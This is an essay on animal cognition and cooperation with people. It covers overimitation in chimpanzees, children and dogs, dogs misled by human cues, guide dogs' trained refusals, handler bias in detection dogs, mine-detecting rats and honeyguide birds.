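In Yale Alumni Magazine's *Dogs vs toddlers*, Angie Johnston, a psychologist who studied copying in dogs at Yale, gives the example of children washing their hands. They copy an adult who uses soap and keeps her hands under the tap for half a minute, without knowing what either step is for. A child who left out steps that seemed pointless might skip the soap. Yale Scientific's *Canines are Over Overimitation* uses the example of lighting a fire by spinning a stick, which seems useless until the first spark appears.

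Whether to copy a step that looks pointless depends on what the learner loses by leaving it out. Let p be the chance that the step is necessary, G the value of the result, and c the cost of performing the step. Copying the step is better on average if

pG > c

If poking a stick into a hole takes effort equal to a hundredth of the food's value, an animal should copy the poke even if there is only a 2 per cent chance that it matters. Once the animal can see that the poke does nothing, that chance falls to zero and the animal should stop copying it.

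### Opaque and transparent boxes

*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) tested whether chimpanzees behave this way, using 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. A person removed a bolt from the top of a box and pushed a stick into the hole beneath it, where the stick only hit a barrier. The person then opened a small door at the front, put the stick into a tube and pulled out some food. Each chimpanzee watched this three times before its first try.

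One version of the box was opaque, and the other was transparent enough to show the barrier stopping the stick. The food tube was dark in both, so the chimpanzees could not see the food and aim for it. Half of them began with the opaque box and half with the transparent one. The researchers then ran the same test with 16 children aged three and four, using a sticker as the reward. The table shows each group's median share of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole.

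| Group | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 0% | 8% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, transparent box first | 75% | 80% |

The chimpanzees that began with the opaque box copied the useless step, then almost entirely stopped once they could see inside. Those that began with the transparent box mostly ignored the top hole and went on ignoring it when the box was opaque. This second group seems to have learned something about the box that they could still use when the mechanism was hidden.

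Each group had only six chimpanzees, so the percentages are rough. But follow-up tests support the idea that the animals understood why the top hole was useless. They usually chose a rake that would touch a piece of food over one that would miss it, and usually avoided a rake whose path ended at a clear barrier.

The children kept using the top hole whichever box they had. Horner and Whiten had tried to remove any pressure to copy by telling the children to do whatever they thought necessary and then leaving the room. Children of this age can generally tell which parts of a device matter, so they probably weren't confused about the barrier. Horner and Whiten suggest that the children thought every action they were shown was intentional. In an earlier study, three-year-olds could leave out a useless action when the demonstrator had said "Oops" after it.

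Overimitation is copying actions that plainly do nothing towards the goal. In *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?*, Huber, Popovová and colleagues (2018) describe a more recent experiment in which most children overimitated and none of the bonobos did. They also say that the chimpanzees in the puzzle-box experiment did not copy the useless action at all. That is nearly true of the transparent box, but the chimpanzees readily copied the action with the opaque box, which was reasonable because they could not tell that it was useless.

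### Do apes copy actions or results?

An ape that watches a person use a tool might imitate, copying what the person did, or emulate, working towards the same result in its own way. The difference matters for trust because an animal that imitates adopts the person's whole method, including its faults. An animal that emulates relies on the person only to learn that the result is possible and perhaps something about how the object works.

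Chimpanzees seem to emulate more than children do. In *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005), Call, Carpenter and Tomasello found that chimpanzees mostly copied the results of a demonstration, while children often copied the actions. According to Horner and Whiten, chimpanzees that had watched a person fail with one method could ignore it and use the alternative.

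Horner and Whiten argue that chimpanzees can also imitate when they cannot see how something works. Their chimpanzees that had watched the person lift the door on the front of the box nearly always lifted it, while those that had watched the person slide it lifted it about a third of the time. Critics reply that chimpanzees naturally poke sticks into holes, so the animals may have learned only where to poke. This objection doesn't apply to the door, but an ape could learn which way the door opens by watching it move, without paying attention to the person's hand.

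Experiments with orangutans have given conflicting results. In a 1995 experiment that Horner and Whiten discuss, orangutans watched a person or another orangutan work a lever to get food from an opaque box, but failed to do it themselves. The experimenters concluded that orangutans were poor imitators. Horner and Whiten suspect instead that the lever movements were too small and too similar for the animals to tell apart.

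In the same decade, Anne Russon and Biruté Galdikas described ex-captive orangutans at a camp in Indonesian Borneo that copied the daily routines of the people there. The orangutans hung up hammocks and tried to siphon fuel. One copied parts of the cook's fire-making routine but never got a fire going. An orangutan seems unlikely to start fanning a fire without having watched people do it. But these animals ranged freely, so the observers could not know everything each one had seen or tried before.

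Close contact with people may explain some of the difference. Horner and Whiten cite a 1993 study in which human-raised chimpanzees copied new actions on objects much better than chimpanzees raised by their mothers. Some researchers have proposed that only human-raised apes can imitate. If the chimpanzees on Ngamba Island did imitate, they are evidence against this, because they had spent much of their time with other chimpanzees and had no training in using human objects.

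### Dogs that copy useless actions

Pet dogs have much more experience of people than most apes do, and they sometimes copy human actions that serve no purpose. Huber and colleagues had dog owners in Vienna get down on their hands and knees and touch two coloured dots on a wall with their noses. The owners then nosed aside a small sliding door and took out a piece of sausage. The dots were 130 centimetres from the door to make the dogs less likely to think that touching the dots opened it.

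Of the 60 dogs, 15 saw their owner touch only the dots, 15 saw their owner open only the door, and 30 saw both. About half the dogs that had seen their owner touch the dots touched at least one themselves, compared with 2 of the 15 that had not. Only two dogs copied exactly, touching both dots in the right order and pushing the door in the right direction. The rest may simply have gone to places where their owner had been doing something interesting.

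The same laboratory then repeated the experiment with another 60 dogs, with an unfamiliar woman replacing the owner. Each row of the table counts only dogs that had seen the action in question.

| What the dog did | After watching its owner | After watching a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Touched at least one dot | 22 of 45 | 8 of 45 |
| Touched both dots | 11 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Opened the door and got the food | 15 of 45 | 11 of 45 |

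The dogs were nearly as good at getting the food after watching the stranger, but they copied the useless action much less. The researchers concluded that dogs copy such actions for social reasons, perhaps to please their owners or because they treat the task as a game. Attention could also matter, since dogs generally pay more attention to their owners than to other people, and the dogs that touched the dots in the first experiment had watched their owners for longer. The study also used only one stranger, so something particular about her could have affected the result.

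Johnston, Holden and Santos (2017), in *Exploring the evolutionary origins of overimitation*, concluded the opposite about dogs. A person pushed a useless lever on the side of a plastic box, then lifted a lid to reveal a treat. On the first of four trials, 75 per cent of dogs and 54 per cent of dingoes did both. Both species used the lever less over the trials, although about half of the animals still used it on the last one. The researchers concluded that the animals were learning to leave out the useless step, which children tend not to do. Two further experiments suggested that the animals had been exploring the box more than copying the person.

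Huber and colleagues find this conclusion surprising because most of the dogs used the lever at first. They also doubt that a dog could tell from a metre away that a lever has no effect. Exploration could plausibly explain why dogs used the lever, which looked like a dog toy. It is a less plausible explanation for why they touched dots on a wall, since they seldom did so unless they had seen someone do it. The two sets of results are compatible if dogs start by copying and then change their behaviour as they gain experience.

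More recent work makes it unlikely that dogs copy useless actions because they misunderstand what the actions do. In Mackie and Huber (2023), *Socially priming dogs in an overimitation task*, dogs often copied the useless action after getting the food. Mackie and Huber (2024), in *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*, let some dogs find out for themselves that opening a bucket gave them a ball and stepping on a box did not. These dogs still copied their owners by stepping on the box. Prior experience had more to do with when the dogs copied than with how often.

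Direct tests of the social explanation have given it less support. Huber, Kubala and Cimarelli (2022), in *Overimitation in Dogs*, found no significant overall link between a dog's copying and the quality of its relationship with its owner. In the 2023 experiment, prompting dogs to think of their owners before the demonstration had no significant effect either. *Watched or not* found that it also made no difference whether the owner was watching the dog. The difference between owners and strangers is still the best evidence that dogs copy for social reasons.

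Overimitation in dogs is weak evidence that they trust people too much, because a dog that eats the sausage and then touches a dot loses almost nothing by copying. Better evidence would be cases where a dog relies on a person and gets less than it would have by using its own senses.

### The toy behind the wrong screen

Ten-month-old infants who have found a toy in one place several times often keep searching there even after watching someone hide it in another. Topál, Gergely and colleagues (2009) found in *Differential sensitivity to human communication in dogs, wolves, and human infants* that dogs also make this well-known mistake, and that it depends on how the person behaves.

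*Dogs and babies prone to same classic mistake* (Yong, 2009) describes how an experimenter hid a toy behind one of two screens several times, then hid it behind the other while the dog watched. When the experimenter called the dog's name, made eye contact and waved, dogs went to the wrong screen on 75 per cent of trials. This fell to 39 per cent without these cues, and to 17 per cent when nobody was there and a transparent string moved the toy.

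The dogs preferred to search the old place, although they had just watched the toy go somewhere else. If the cues had only distracted them, they should have searched the two places about equally. Ten wolves with extensive experience of people did well whatever the experimenter did.

The dogs' mistake differed slightly from the infants'. When a new experimenter took over before the toy changed places, infants still searched the old place but dogs did not. Infants seem to learn that the toy belongs there, whoever is hiding it, while dogs seem to connect what they have learned with a particular person. Similarly, dogs that stop following one misleading person will still follow the next.

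Two criticisms appeared in *Science* the following year. Fiset (2010), in a *Comment on "Differential sensitivity to human communication"*, argued that the search task was unusual and that the string condition, which had no person, was an inadequate control. On the trials when the toy changed places, the experimenter had also pretended to hide something at the old place. The string condition removed both this pretence and the ostensive cues, so it cannot show which of them misled the dogs. Marshall, Passalacqua and colleagues (2010) argued that local enhancement was enough to explain the errors, meaning that the experimenter's signals simply drew the dogs to a place.

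Topál, Miklósi and colleagues (2010), in *Response to comments on "Differential Sensitivity to Human Communication"*, accepted that attention and local enhancement play a part, but presented new evidence and argued that a particular susceptibility to human signals also contributes. Kis, Topál and colleagues (2012), in *Does the A-not-B error in adult pet dogs indicate sensitivity*, then removed two disputed features. Dogs no longer fetched the toy on the early trials, so they could not form a habit of running to the old place, and the experimenter no longer pretended to hide anything there later. Dogs still tended to search the old place after ostensive hiding.

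This rules out the simplest version of the criticism. Kis and colleagues also found that dogs made fewer errors when the experimenter used ostensive cues at the new place, and took this as further evidence that communication matters. But local enhancement predicts the same result, because signals at the new place should draw dogs there.

Dobos, Lugosi and Pongrácz (2025), in *Do ostensive verbal signals have a unique importance when communicating with dogs?*, tried to separate the effect of tone of voice from that of other signals. They tested 75 dogs from breeds developed to work closely with people, such as herding dogs, and more independent breeds, such as terriers and sled dogs. An experimenter hid a reward twice in one place and then moved to another. She either addressed the dog in an ostensive tone or recited a short poem in a neutral one, and otherwise behaved the same way.

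Nearly all the dogs succeeded on the first two trials. When the reward changed places, all four groups except the cooperative breeds that heard the poem fell to chance level. An ostensive tone therefore seems to have worsened the cooperative breeds' performance, as Topál and colleagues would predict. The independent breeds did badly even with the poem, apparently because they paid little attention to the experimenter and went back to where they had last found the reward. A score at chance level is also weaker evidence of misplaced trust than errors on 75 per cent of trials, since a dog that forgot where the reward was would do as well by guessing.

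Other experiments suggest that dogs can make this mistake without any human influence. *Social Interaction with an "Unidentified Moving Object" Elicits A-Not-B Error* reports the same error in dogs that had interacted with a moving object instead of a person. In *Dogs' insensitivity to scaffolding behaviour in an A-not-B task*, dogs learned to reach a treat through a gap, which the researchers then moved. Most dogs first headed for the old gap, whether or not a person pointed to the new one or showed them the route, so some of the error is evidently habit.

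Cats are a useful comparison because they also live with people. According to *Human ostension enhances attentiveness but not performance in domestic pigs*, cats made fewer search errors when the experimenter used ostensive cues, probably because the cues helped them pay attention. We would expect this result if the cues only attracted attention. Dogs do worse with the same kind of cues, which suggests that they respond to them differently.

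### Less food, and a point against the nose

In the hidden-toy experiments, a dog that made a mistake often lost only a few seconds. Dobos and colleagues, for example, let dogs that first looked in the wrong place keep searching until they found the reward. The loss from following a person is clearer in experiments with different amounts of food.

In 2008, Prato-Previde and colleagues reported that pet dogs normally preferred the larger of two amounts of food, but chose the smaller one more often when their owner showed a preference for it. The dogs could see both amounts, so they did not need the owner's help. *Do Dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) Make Counterproductive Choices* (2012), by members of the same group, found that handling the smaller amount had a strong effect on the dogs' choices, while ostensive cues had only a mild one. This fits the local enhancement account better than the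 idea that dogs accept a person's judgement about which food is best.

Dogs can also follow a person when their own nose would give them the right answer. In 2003, Szetei and colleagues in Budapest let dogs smell or see which of two pots held food, then had a person point to the empty one. Dogs that had only smelled the food were more easily misled than dogs that had seen it, which is surprising because dogs rely so much on smell. However, a dog may be less certain about a smell in a room where someone has just handled food than about something it has watched happen. Handlers can sway even trained detection dogs.

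### When seeing for themselves makes animals less trusting

These experiments suggest that animals defer to people less when they can see the relevant facts for themselves. The best evidence is the chimpanzees' change of behaviour when the box became transparent, because nothing else about the box or the demonstration was different. The dogs in Budapest also trusted a misleading pointing gesture less when they had seen where the food was. But the chimpanzees had to see how a mechanism worked, while the dogs only had to see where something was, so the same process may not explain both.

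There are clear exceptions. Children could see that the top hole was useless and still used it, and dogs that watched a toy go behind one screen searched behind the other. An animal that can see for itself may therefore depend less on people but still follow them for social reasons or out of habit.

Comparisons between species are even less reliable. The chimpanzees left out the useless step as soon as they had the transparent box, whereas dogs had to try the useless lever several times before they used it less. Chimpanzees may understand mechanisms better. But people also train pet dogs to do many things with no visible purpose, and trained dogs in the first Vienna experiment were more likely to touch both dots. Few apes have had such training, and the experiments used different boxes, rewards and demonstrators.

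A transparent mechanism also helps only if the animal can understand it. *Learning from other's mistakes?* (Horner and Whiten, 2007) tested chimpanzees and children with a trap tube, in which food falls into a trap if the learner pushes it the wrong way. Those that watched a person make this mistake as well as succeed mastered the task no faster than those that saw only successes. Two of the six chimpanzees eventually found a way to avoid the trap, but seemingly without understanding how it worked.

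## How working animals share tasks with humans and when they refuse

People use guide dogs and detection dogs to perceive what they cannot see or smell themselves. A working dog that trusts a person's direction over its own senses can therefore put someone in danger, while a pet dog that trusts a pointing hand over its own nose loses only a snack. These partnerships need some way for the animal to act on what it perceives when the person believes something else.

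### Who decides what in a guide dog team

A guide dog's handler chooses where to go. According to BC & Alberta Guide Dogs' *Guide Dogs & Navigation*, the handler has to know the route and gives commands such as "forward" and "left", while the dog walks in a straight line, stops at kerbs and keeps the path safe. The dog cannot read traffic lights, so the handler listens to the traffic and decides when to cross. In *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023), a handbook from the American guide dog school Pilot Dogs, the handler is responsible for checking that it is safe to enter the street, and the dog for evading any moving car that threatens them on the way across.

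This division mostly follows what each partner is good at. A blind person can memorise a street plan but may not hear a quiet car or notice a low branch. Dogs learn the routes they walk often but are much less dependable on new ones. When researchers took 23 guide dogs along a path once and then tested them with a blindfolded instructor, only 7 could repeat the route and 10 could find the way back, but 20 managed a detour when the path was blocked.

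Guide dogs and their owners often switch who leads. Researchers observed British and Hungarian blind people on half-hour walks with their guide dogs and recorded which partner started each action. They also sent guide dogs with their blind owners, and pet dogs with blindfolded owners, through an obstacle course. Partners rarely started many actions in a row, though guide dogs started avoiding an obstacle or stepping up more often than their owners did.

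The researchers suggested that domestication had selected dogs for this ability to take turns leading. The pet dogs behaved similarly in some respects, which fits the suggestion, but they could also have learned this behavior from years of walking with people.

### Intelligent disobedience

If a handler misjudges the traffic and says "forward" as a car approaches, the guide dog should stay where it is. The Seeing Eye, an American guide dog school, called this intelligent disobedience, meaning a working animal's trained refusal of a command that would cause harm. Its *Seeing Eye Dogs* also gives the example of a command to step off a subway platform when no train is there.

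The idea that a guide dog should sometimes disobey was unusual in the 1930s. *Cocreating guide dog partnerships*, a history of American guide dog training in that decade, contrasts it with the complete subservience that trainers expected of protection dogs. The people who developed guide dog training believed that a dog would obey and disobey at the right times only if it was attached to its handler, so they managed that relationship carefully at every stage.

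Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience* describes how, a few decades ago, trainers rapped a cane on obstacles to frighten dogs into avoiding them and walked dogs into moving cars. Many of the dogs dropped out. Pilot Dogs now has its teams rehearse refusals and praise the dog for them.

Handlers need training too. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* warns them that the dog may judge traffic differently than they do. After the dog reacts to a car, handlers should let it keep watching the car and give it only verbal praise. Scolding the dog or pushing on would teach it that refusing doesn't work.

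Handlers can reasonably accept refusals because a mistaken one usually does little harm. Suppose being hit by a car is 10,000 times as bad as waiting at the kerb for no reason. The handler should then wait even if only one refusal in 1,000 is justified. This reasoning depends on the kerb being safe. Stopping in the middle of the road can be dangerous, so a dog there may have to back up or hurry past the car.

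How reliably guide dogs refuse is less clear. Pilot Dogs tells handlers that most dogs keep the skill, but no controlled test seems to have measured how often dogs miss a real danger or refuse without good reason. Such a test would be hard to run because nobody can ethically send a blind person in front of an unexpected car, and a dog may recognise a staged encounter from its training.

Indirect evidence about refusals doesn't help much. *Many Pros and a Little Cons*, a study of people with their first guide dog, cites research in New Zealand in which 36 per cent of 118 guide dogs were returned before retirement age. The reasons included illness in the dog or the handler and changes in the handler's life, so the figure is not a failure rate for refusals. Owners interviewed for *She's a dog at the end of the day* were especially pleased with dogs that obeyed a command the first time. They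 depend on that obedience every day but may seldom need a dog to save them from a car.

### Detection dogs and what their handlers believe

Detection dogs search for drugs, explosives and other targets by smell. A dog that finds its target should give an alert, a trained signal such as sitting or barking. The dog's sense of smell is far better than the handler's, but the handler decides where the dog searches and whether its behaviour counts as an alert.

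*Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) tested whether a handler's beliefs affect the result of a dog's search. Eighteen certified drug and explosives teams each searched four rooms in a church twice, for a total of 144 searches. UC Davis Health (2011) reports that handlers were told that each room might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper marked the location of a scent in two of the rooms. The researchers had hidden no target scents, but had put sausages and tennis balls in two rooms, one with red paper and one without, as decoys for the dogs.

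Every alert was therefore a mistake, and the handlers reported 225. Only 15 per cent of searches ended without an alert, and only one team made no mistakes. In the rooms with red paper, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than anywhere else. The paper, which meant something only to the handlers, influenced the location of alerts more than the sausages and tennis balls did.

The average number of alerts did not differ reliably between the four rooms, and the handlers expected to find something in every room. The red paper evidently affected where handlers reported alerts, but without a room they believed was empty, the experiment cannot show how many of the 225 alerts came from their expectations.

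Dog trainers and handlers denounced the study, and Lit could not get them to cooperate in further research, according to NPR's *Eliminating Police Bias When Handling Drug-Sniffing Dogs* (2017). Ensminger and Papet (2011) argued in *Cueing and Probable Cause* that some smell could have lingered in the rooms, because an experimenter had carried bagged marijuana and about 170 grams of gunpowder into each one at the start of the day to keep up the deception. Many trainers use no more than ten grams of gunpowder. Ensminger and Papet also objected that the researchers ran no trials in rooms that had never held drugs or explosives.

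Lingering smell could explain some of the alerts, but it doesn't explain well why they clustered at the red paper. A more serious objection is that nobody filmed the searches, so it is hard to tell what caused the alerts. The dogs may have responded to signals from their handlers, or the handlers may have mistaken ordinary sniffing for an alert. The team would be wrong in either case, but the dog would have given up its own judgement only in the first.

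### Later tests

In *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) filmed 20 professional dog-and-handler teams and 39 sport teams, whose owners train dogs to find scents as a hobby. Each team searched three areas. The first two held one target each, and the third was empty. Half the handlers knew there were exactly two targets and one empty area, while the others knew only that there were three areas.

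In the empty third area, 40 per cent of professional teams and 51 per cent of sport teams gave a false alert. Handlers who had been told about the empty area did no better than those who had not. This appears to contradict the church experiment, but the instructions may have done little to change what handlers believed. In a survey afterwards, informed and uninformed handlers gave similar answers about whether they had expected a target there. Many teams had also missed one of the first two targets, so their handlers could reasonably think that one was still to come.

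False alerts also have causes other than the handler's belief. Of eight sport handlers who had found both targets and knew there were no more, two still called an alert in the empty area. Among sport teams, false alerts came about 20 seconds later in a search than correct ones. DeChant and colleagues suggest that a dog that has found nothing for a while may try an alert in the hope of a reward.

The films also showed that dogs sometimes noticed a target that their team failed to report. At missed targets, professional teams' dogs had sniffed 9.5 seconds longer than at a comparable spot nearby, and sport dogs had sniffed 3 seconds longer. A handler watching for changes in sniffing might have caught some of these targets, but would also have called more false alerts.

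Evaluators can also influence a team. *Strengthening operational performance in canine detection teams* (Quigley-McBride et al., 2026) analysed six years of drug certification tests involving 133 teams. When the evaluator knew where the drugs were, 94 per cent of teams passed the vehicle search and 100 per cent passed the luggage search. In double-blind tests, where neither the evaluator nor the handler knew, the pass rates were 72 and 88 per cent. Evaluators who knew the locations had probably revealed some of them to the teams. Inexperience with the double-blind format may also explain part of the drop, since many teams that failed a double-blind test passed on their second attempt.

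Even a dog that ignores people entirely can be wrong. Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025), in *Explosive detection canines in the field*, tested 56 explosives teams against an American standard that requires at least 90 per cent correct alerts and fewer than 10 per cent false ones. No team met it, although the evaluators knew where the explosives were and could have unintentionally helped the dogs. The best team found 88 per cent. The researchers think many dogs had rarely trained with some of the explosives.

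### Why the better nose loses

A dog can learn to read its handler much as Clever Hans read his questioners. Papet, who has trained and tested detection teams, found that handlers could cue a dog by staring at a hiding place, tightening the leash, stopping suddenly or reaching for the reward too early. The dog has a reason to use these signals if the handler rewards alerts he believes are correct.

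Let p be the chance that an alert earns a reward, R the value of the reward, and C what the dog loses if the alert earns nothing, such as time and effort. Alerting is worthwhile for the dog if

pR > (1 − p)C

If R is four times C, the dog gains by alerting whenever p is above 20 per cent. Suppose it is standing at a suitcase that smells of nothing unusual and has a 2 per cent chance of holding drugs. The handler is convinced it holds drugs and would reward an alert nine times out of ten. If he rewards alerts based on that belief, p is 90 per cent and the dog should alert. If the reward comes only after someone finds drugs, p is 2 per cent and the dog, with the same sense of smell, should move on.

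A handler's influence can make even a dog's correct alert useless as evidence. *Feasibility study on using a detection dog to localize hibernacula* describes a dog that searched for adders' winter shelters. At one site it indicated the right place, but the handler, who knew what earlier surveys had found, had unintentionally steered it there. The researchers counted only the dog's success at another site, where nobody with it had prior information.

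Police searches can have the same problem. Gunnar Fulmer, a police dog handler in Washington State, told NPR that officers mainly use the dogs to confirm what they already suspect, and that they get an alert about 99 per cent of the time. Suppose 60 per cent of the cars that officers suspect really contain drugs. If the dog alerts to 99 per cent of them, the chance that a car with an alert contains drugs can be at most

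0.60 / 0.99 = 0.606

The alert raises the probability from 60 per cent to at most 60.6 per cent. Fulmer's explanation is that officers already know what is in the car, but if they are nearly always right, the dog still adds almost nothing. An Arizona court quoted by Ensminger and Papet made a similar point about another dog that alerted nearly every time.

Some police dogs are more informative than this. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *NSW Police Use of Drug Dogs and Strip Searches Slammed as Ineffective* reports that, over ten years, police in New South Wales found drugs in 40 per cent of the 6,716 strip searches that followed a dog's indication. Most of those searches therefore found no drugs, but the figures imply an even lower rate, about 11 per cent, for the other strip searches. The dogs may have added information, although police probably had different reasons for the other searches.

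When a drug dog alerts and the search finds nothing, handlers often say that the dog smelled a trace of drugs that were no longer there. This is sometimes true, but it also means that the alert need not count as a mistake. Without a clear record of mistakes, neither the handler nor the dog can learn from them.

### Reward and punishment in training

A dog that contradicts its handler may be wrong, and the training method determines what happens to the dog if it is. *Does training method matter?* (Vieira de Castro et al., 2020) compared 92 pet dogs from seven training schools. Of these, 42 came from schools that used rewards, 28 from schools that relied heavily on unpleasant methods such as jerking the leash, and 22 from schools that used such methods less.

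The researchers filmed the dogs in training and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their saliva. Dogs from the harshest schools licked their lips, yawned and panted more than dogs trained with rewards, and their cortisol rose more after training. The researchers also taught the dogs that a bowl in one place held food and a bowl in another did not. Dogs from the harshest schools were slower to approach a bowl placed between the two, which the researchers interpreted as pessimism. Owners had chosen the schools, so differences between owners or dogs could explain part of the result.

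Punishment does not generally seem to make animals more obedient. *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars* (China et al., 2020) compared three groups of 21 dogs that had problems such as not coming when called. One group was trained with electric collars, another by similar trainers without collars, and the third by trainers who focused on rewards. Dogs in the third group were more likely to obey the first command. Their trainers may have been more skilled, but the collars gave no clear advantage.

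Punishment may work better for stopping one strongly tempting action. *Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods* (Johnson and Wynne, 2024) describes a small randomised experiment that tried to stop dogs from chasing a fast-moving lure. In the final tests, all the dogs trained with electric collars refrained, and none of those trained with food did. The dogs yelped when shocked, but the researchers found no other clear signs of distress. The food-trained groups might have needed more time or a different method.

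Harsh training may also make dogs less willing to approach people. Rooney and Cowan (2011), in *Training methods and owner–dog interactions*, visited 53 owners and their dogs at home. Dogs whose owners reported using more punishment interacted less with a stranger, and dogs whose owners used more rewards tended to learn a new task better. Owners may punish difficult dogs more, so this is weak evidence that the training caused these differences.

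None of these studies tested whether punishment makes dogs less likely to refuse a dangerous command. It plausibly would if the trainer punished all disobedience, because the dog cannot know in advance which refusals the person will accept. A trainer who punished only failures to stop for cars would instead be teaching the dog to refuse when a car is coming. Older guide dog methods tried to do this, but they frightened many dogs.

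A dog's work can also depend on its relationship with a particular person. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine detection dogs found fewer targets with a second handler than with the first, and three would not work for the second handler at all. The dogs were also more distracted with the second handler and lowered their tails more often. Because there were only two handlers, a difference in skill between them could partly explain the results.

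### Rats that find landmines

African giant pouched rats can smell explosives and are too light to set off most landmines. A rat on a harness searches a strip of ground and scratches the surface when it smells a mine. *Using trained pouched rats to detect land mines* (Poling and colleagues, 2011) reports that rats searching 93,400 square metres of land in Mozambique found 41 mines and 54 other explosive devices. People who searched the same land with metal detectors found no additional mines.

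The rats gave 0.33 false alarms per 100 square metres, or about 300 over the whole area, which is roughly three for every device they found. This is acceptable because people check each place a rat indicates, so they don't have to decide whether to believe the rat, and a false alarm wastes only some of their time.

But checking takes too long for handlers to reward the rat on the spot. Rewarding every scratch would teach rats to scratch anywhere, and never rewarding any might lead them to stop. In *Landmine-detection rats*, Mahoney and colleagues (2014) tested a solution with five rats on a training field. The researchers pressed a bag of TNT, the explosive in most mines, against the ground in some places and then removed it. They gave the rats food for indicating these places but not for indicating mines, and the rats continued to find the mines accurately.

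### Giving the animal's judgement weight

The rats' trainers could reward accuracy because they had created some places where they knew the right answer. Detection dog trainers can do the same, but anyone who knows the answer may cue the dog. In *Canine detection of explosives under adverse environmental conditions*, the handler never knew where the explosive was. Infrared beams registered the dog's choice, and a tone signalled whether to reward it. In the double-blind sessions of *Exploring canine's olfactive threshold in artificial urine for medical detection*, nobody knew the answer and the dog always got a reward. This prevents cueing, but as normal practice it would reward wrong answers as much as right ones.

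A detection dog also needs to make its own decision, as a guide dog does when it judges an approaching car. Its alert must therefore be clear enough that the handler does not have to interpret it. In one Nebraska case that Ensminger and Papet describe, an officer said his dog had alerted by sniffing more intensely, although it was trained to scratch. The court rejected this and required a signal that others could observe.

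A detection dog comes closest to refusing when it gives no alert, and handlers find that hard to accept. Fred Helfers, a retired police dog handler, designs double-blind tests in which he rolls dice to decide where to hide the drugs, so sometimes several searches in a row contain none. He told NPR that some new teams failed such a sequence because the handlers didn't trust their dogs and kept searching the same car. Similarly, in the experiment by DeChant and colleagues, sport handlers who did not know that one area was empty searched it for 69 seconds longer than those who knew, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often.

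A guide dog's refusal is harder to override than a detection dog's failure to alert, because the guide dog is standing still and the person is holding its harness. A detection dog that has found nothing has to keep searching as long as its handler insists. The handler will accept that the dog has found nothing only if they have agreed beforehand to stop after a fixed number of passes.

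## What gives the human partner a reason to help

A person who neglects a guide dog soon gets worse guidance from it. Few animals have that much influence over the people they deal with, and an animal's caution gives it only limited protection from someone who plans further ahead. The animal is safer if the person also wants to treat it well, either because the person benefits from the partnership or because they are fond of the animal.

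The benefits of a partnership are easiest to see when the animal is wild, because nobody owns or trains it and it can stop cooperating at any time.

### Honeyguides and honey-hunters

The greater honeyguide is a small brown African bird that eats beeswax. It knows where wild bees nest, but the nests are often in crevices high in trees, and the bees sting. People can calm the bees with smoke and open the tree with an axe, but they have trouble finding the nests. The bird approaches a person with a chattering call and flies from tree to tree towards a nest. The person takes the honey, and the bird eats the wax left behind.

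The bird has to guide first, and may lead someone for more than a kilometre before it finds out whether that person will open the nest. Guiding is therefore a form of trust, although a bird that chooses the wrong person usually loses only time and effort.

Yao hunters in the Niassa reserve in northern Mozambique attract honeyguides with a loud trill followed by a grunt. Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested whether this call matters by playing recordings of it, and of other human and animal sounds of similar loudness, on honey-hunting walks. The other sounds were hunters' words and the calls of another bird species, according to the University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016). The hunters' call raised the chance of being guided from about 33 to 66 per cent, and the overall chance of finding a nest this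 way from 17 to 54 per cent. A bird that answers the call probably wastes less time on people who have no axe or no interest in honey.

Hadza hunters in Tanzania use a melodic whistle instead. Spottiswoode and Wood (2023), in *Culturally-determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides*, tested both calls in Tanzania and Mozambique. The University of Cambridge's *Successful honey-hunters know how to communicate with wild birds* reports that birds in Tanzania were over three times more likely to cooperate with people using the Hadza whistle than with people using the Yao call. Birds in Mozambique were almost twice as likely to respond to the Yao call as to the whistle. The birds have probably learned what local hunters sound like, since differences in how well the sounds carried did not explain the results.

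Calls also vary over much shorter distances. The University of Cape Town's *Study shows humans use local dialects to communicate with honeyguides* (2026) reports regional dialects in recordings of 131 hunters in 13 villages within the Niassa reserve. Hunters who had moved to another village seemed to adopt the call used there.

A local call therefore works rather like a shared track record. A bird that has eaten well after following people who make a certain call can use that call to choose its next partner, even a person it has never met. But the call does not guarantee good treatment, because a hunter who leaves no wax can make the same call as one who does.

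Honey hunters gain a great deal from honeyguides. *Mutualism and manipulation in Hadza honeyguide interactions* (Wood, Pontzer and colleagues, 2014) estimates that the Hadza get 8 to 10 per cent of their diet with the birds' help. *Hadza foragers say hungry honeyguides lead them to more honey* (Hathaway, 2014) reports that the Hadza found bees' nests at more than five times the rate when the birds guided them. In Niassa, honeyguides locate three-quarters of the yearly honey harvest, according to *Birds guide honey hunters to most of their harvest in Mozambican reserve* (Mongabay, 2025). Because hunters would lose so much without the birds, they might be expected to reward them generously.

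### Keeping the bird hungry

Wood and colleagues found that the Hadza, by contrast, hid, buried and burned honeycomb that the bird could have eaten. The Hadza said that a hungry bird would keep leading them to more nests.

Other groups in the region also withhold wax from the birds. *Understanding the mutualistic interaction between greater honeyguides and four co-existing human cultures* (Laltaika, 2020) reports interviews with 129 people in northern Tanzania. Of the honey-hunters, 97 per cent of Hadza, 75 per cent of Ndorobo, 62 per cent of Sonjo and 33 per cent of Maasai said they withheld wax. To find several nests on one trip, the Ndorobo also pretended not to see the nest a bird had led them to and walked on. The bird typically led them to another.

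These hunters withheld wax mainly to delay the bird's meal until they had enough honey. All the Maasai and Ndorobo, and more than 80 per cent of the Hadza and Sonjo, said that people must reward the bird after the final nest.

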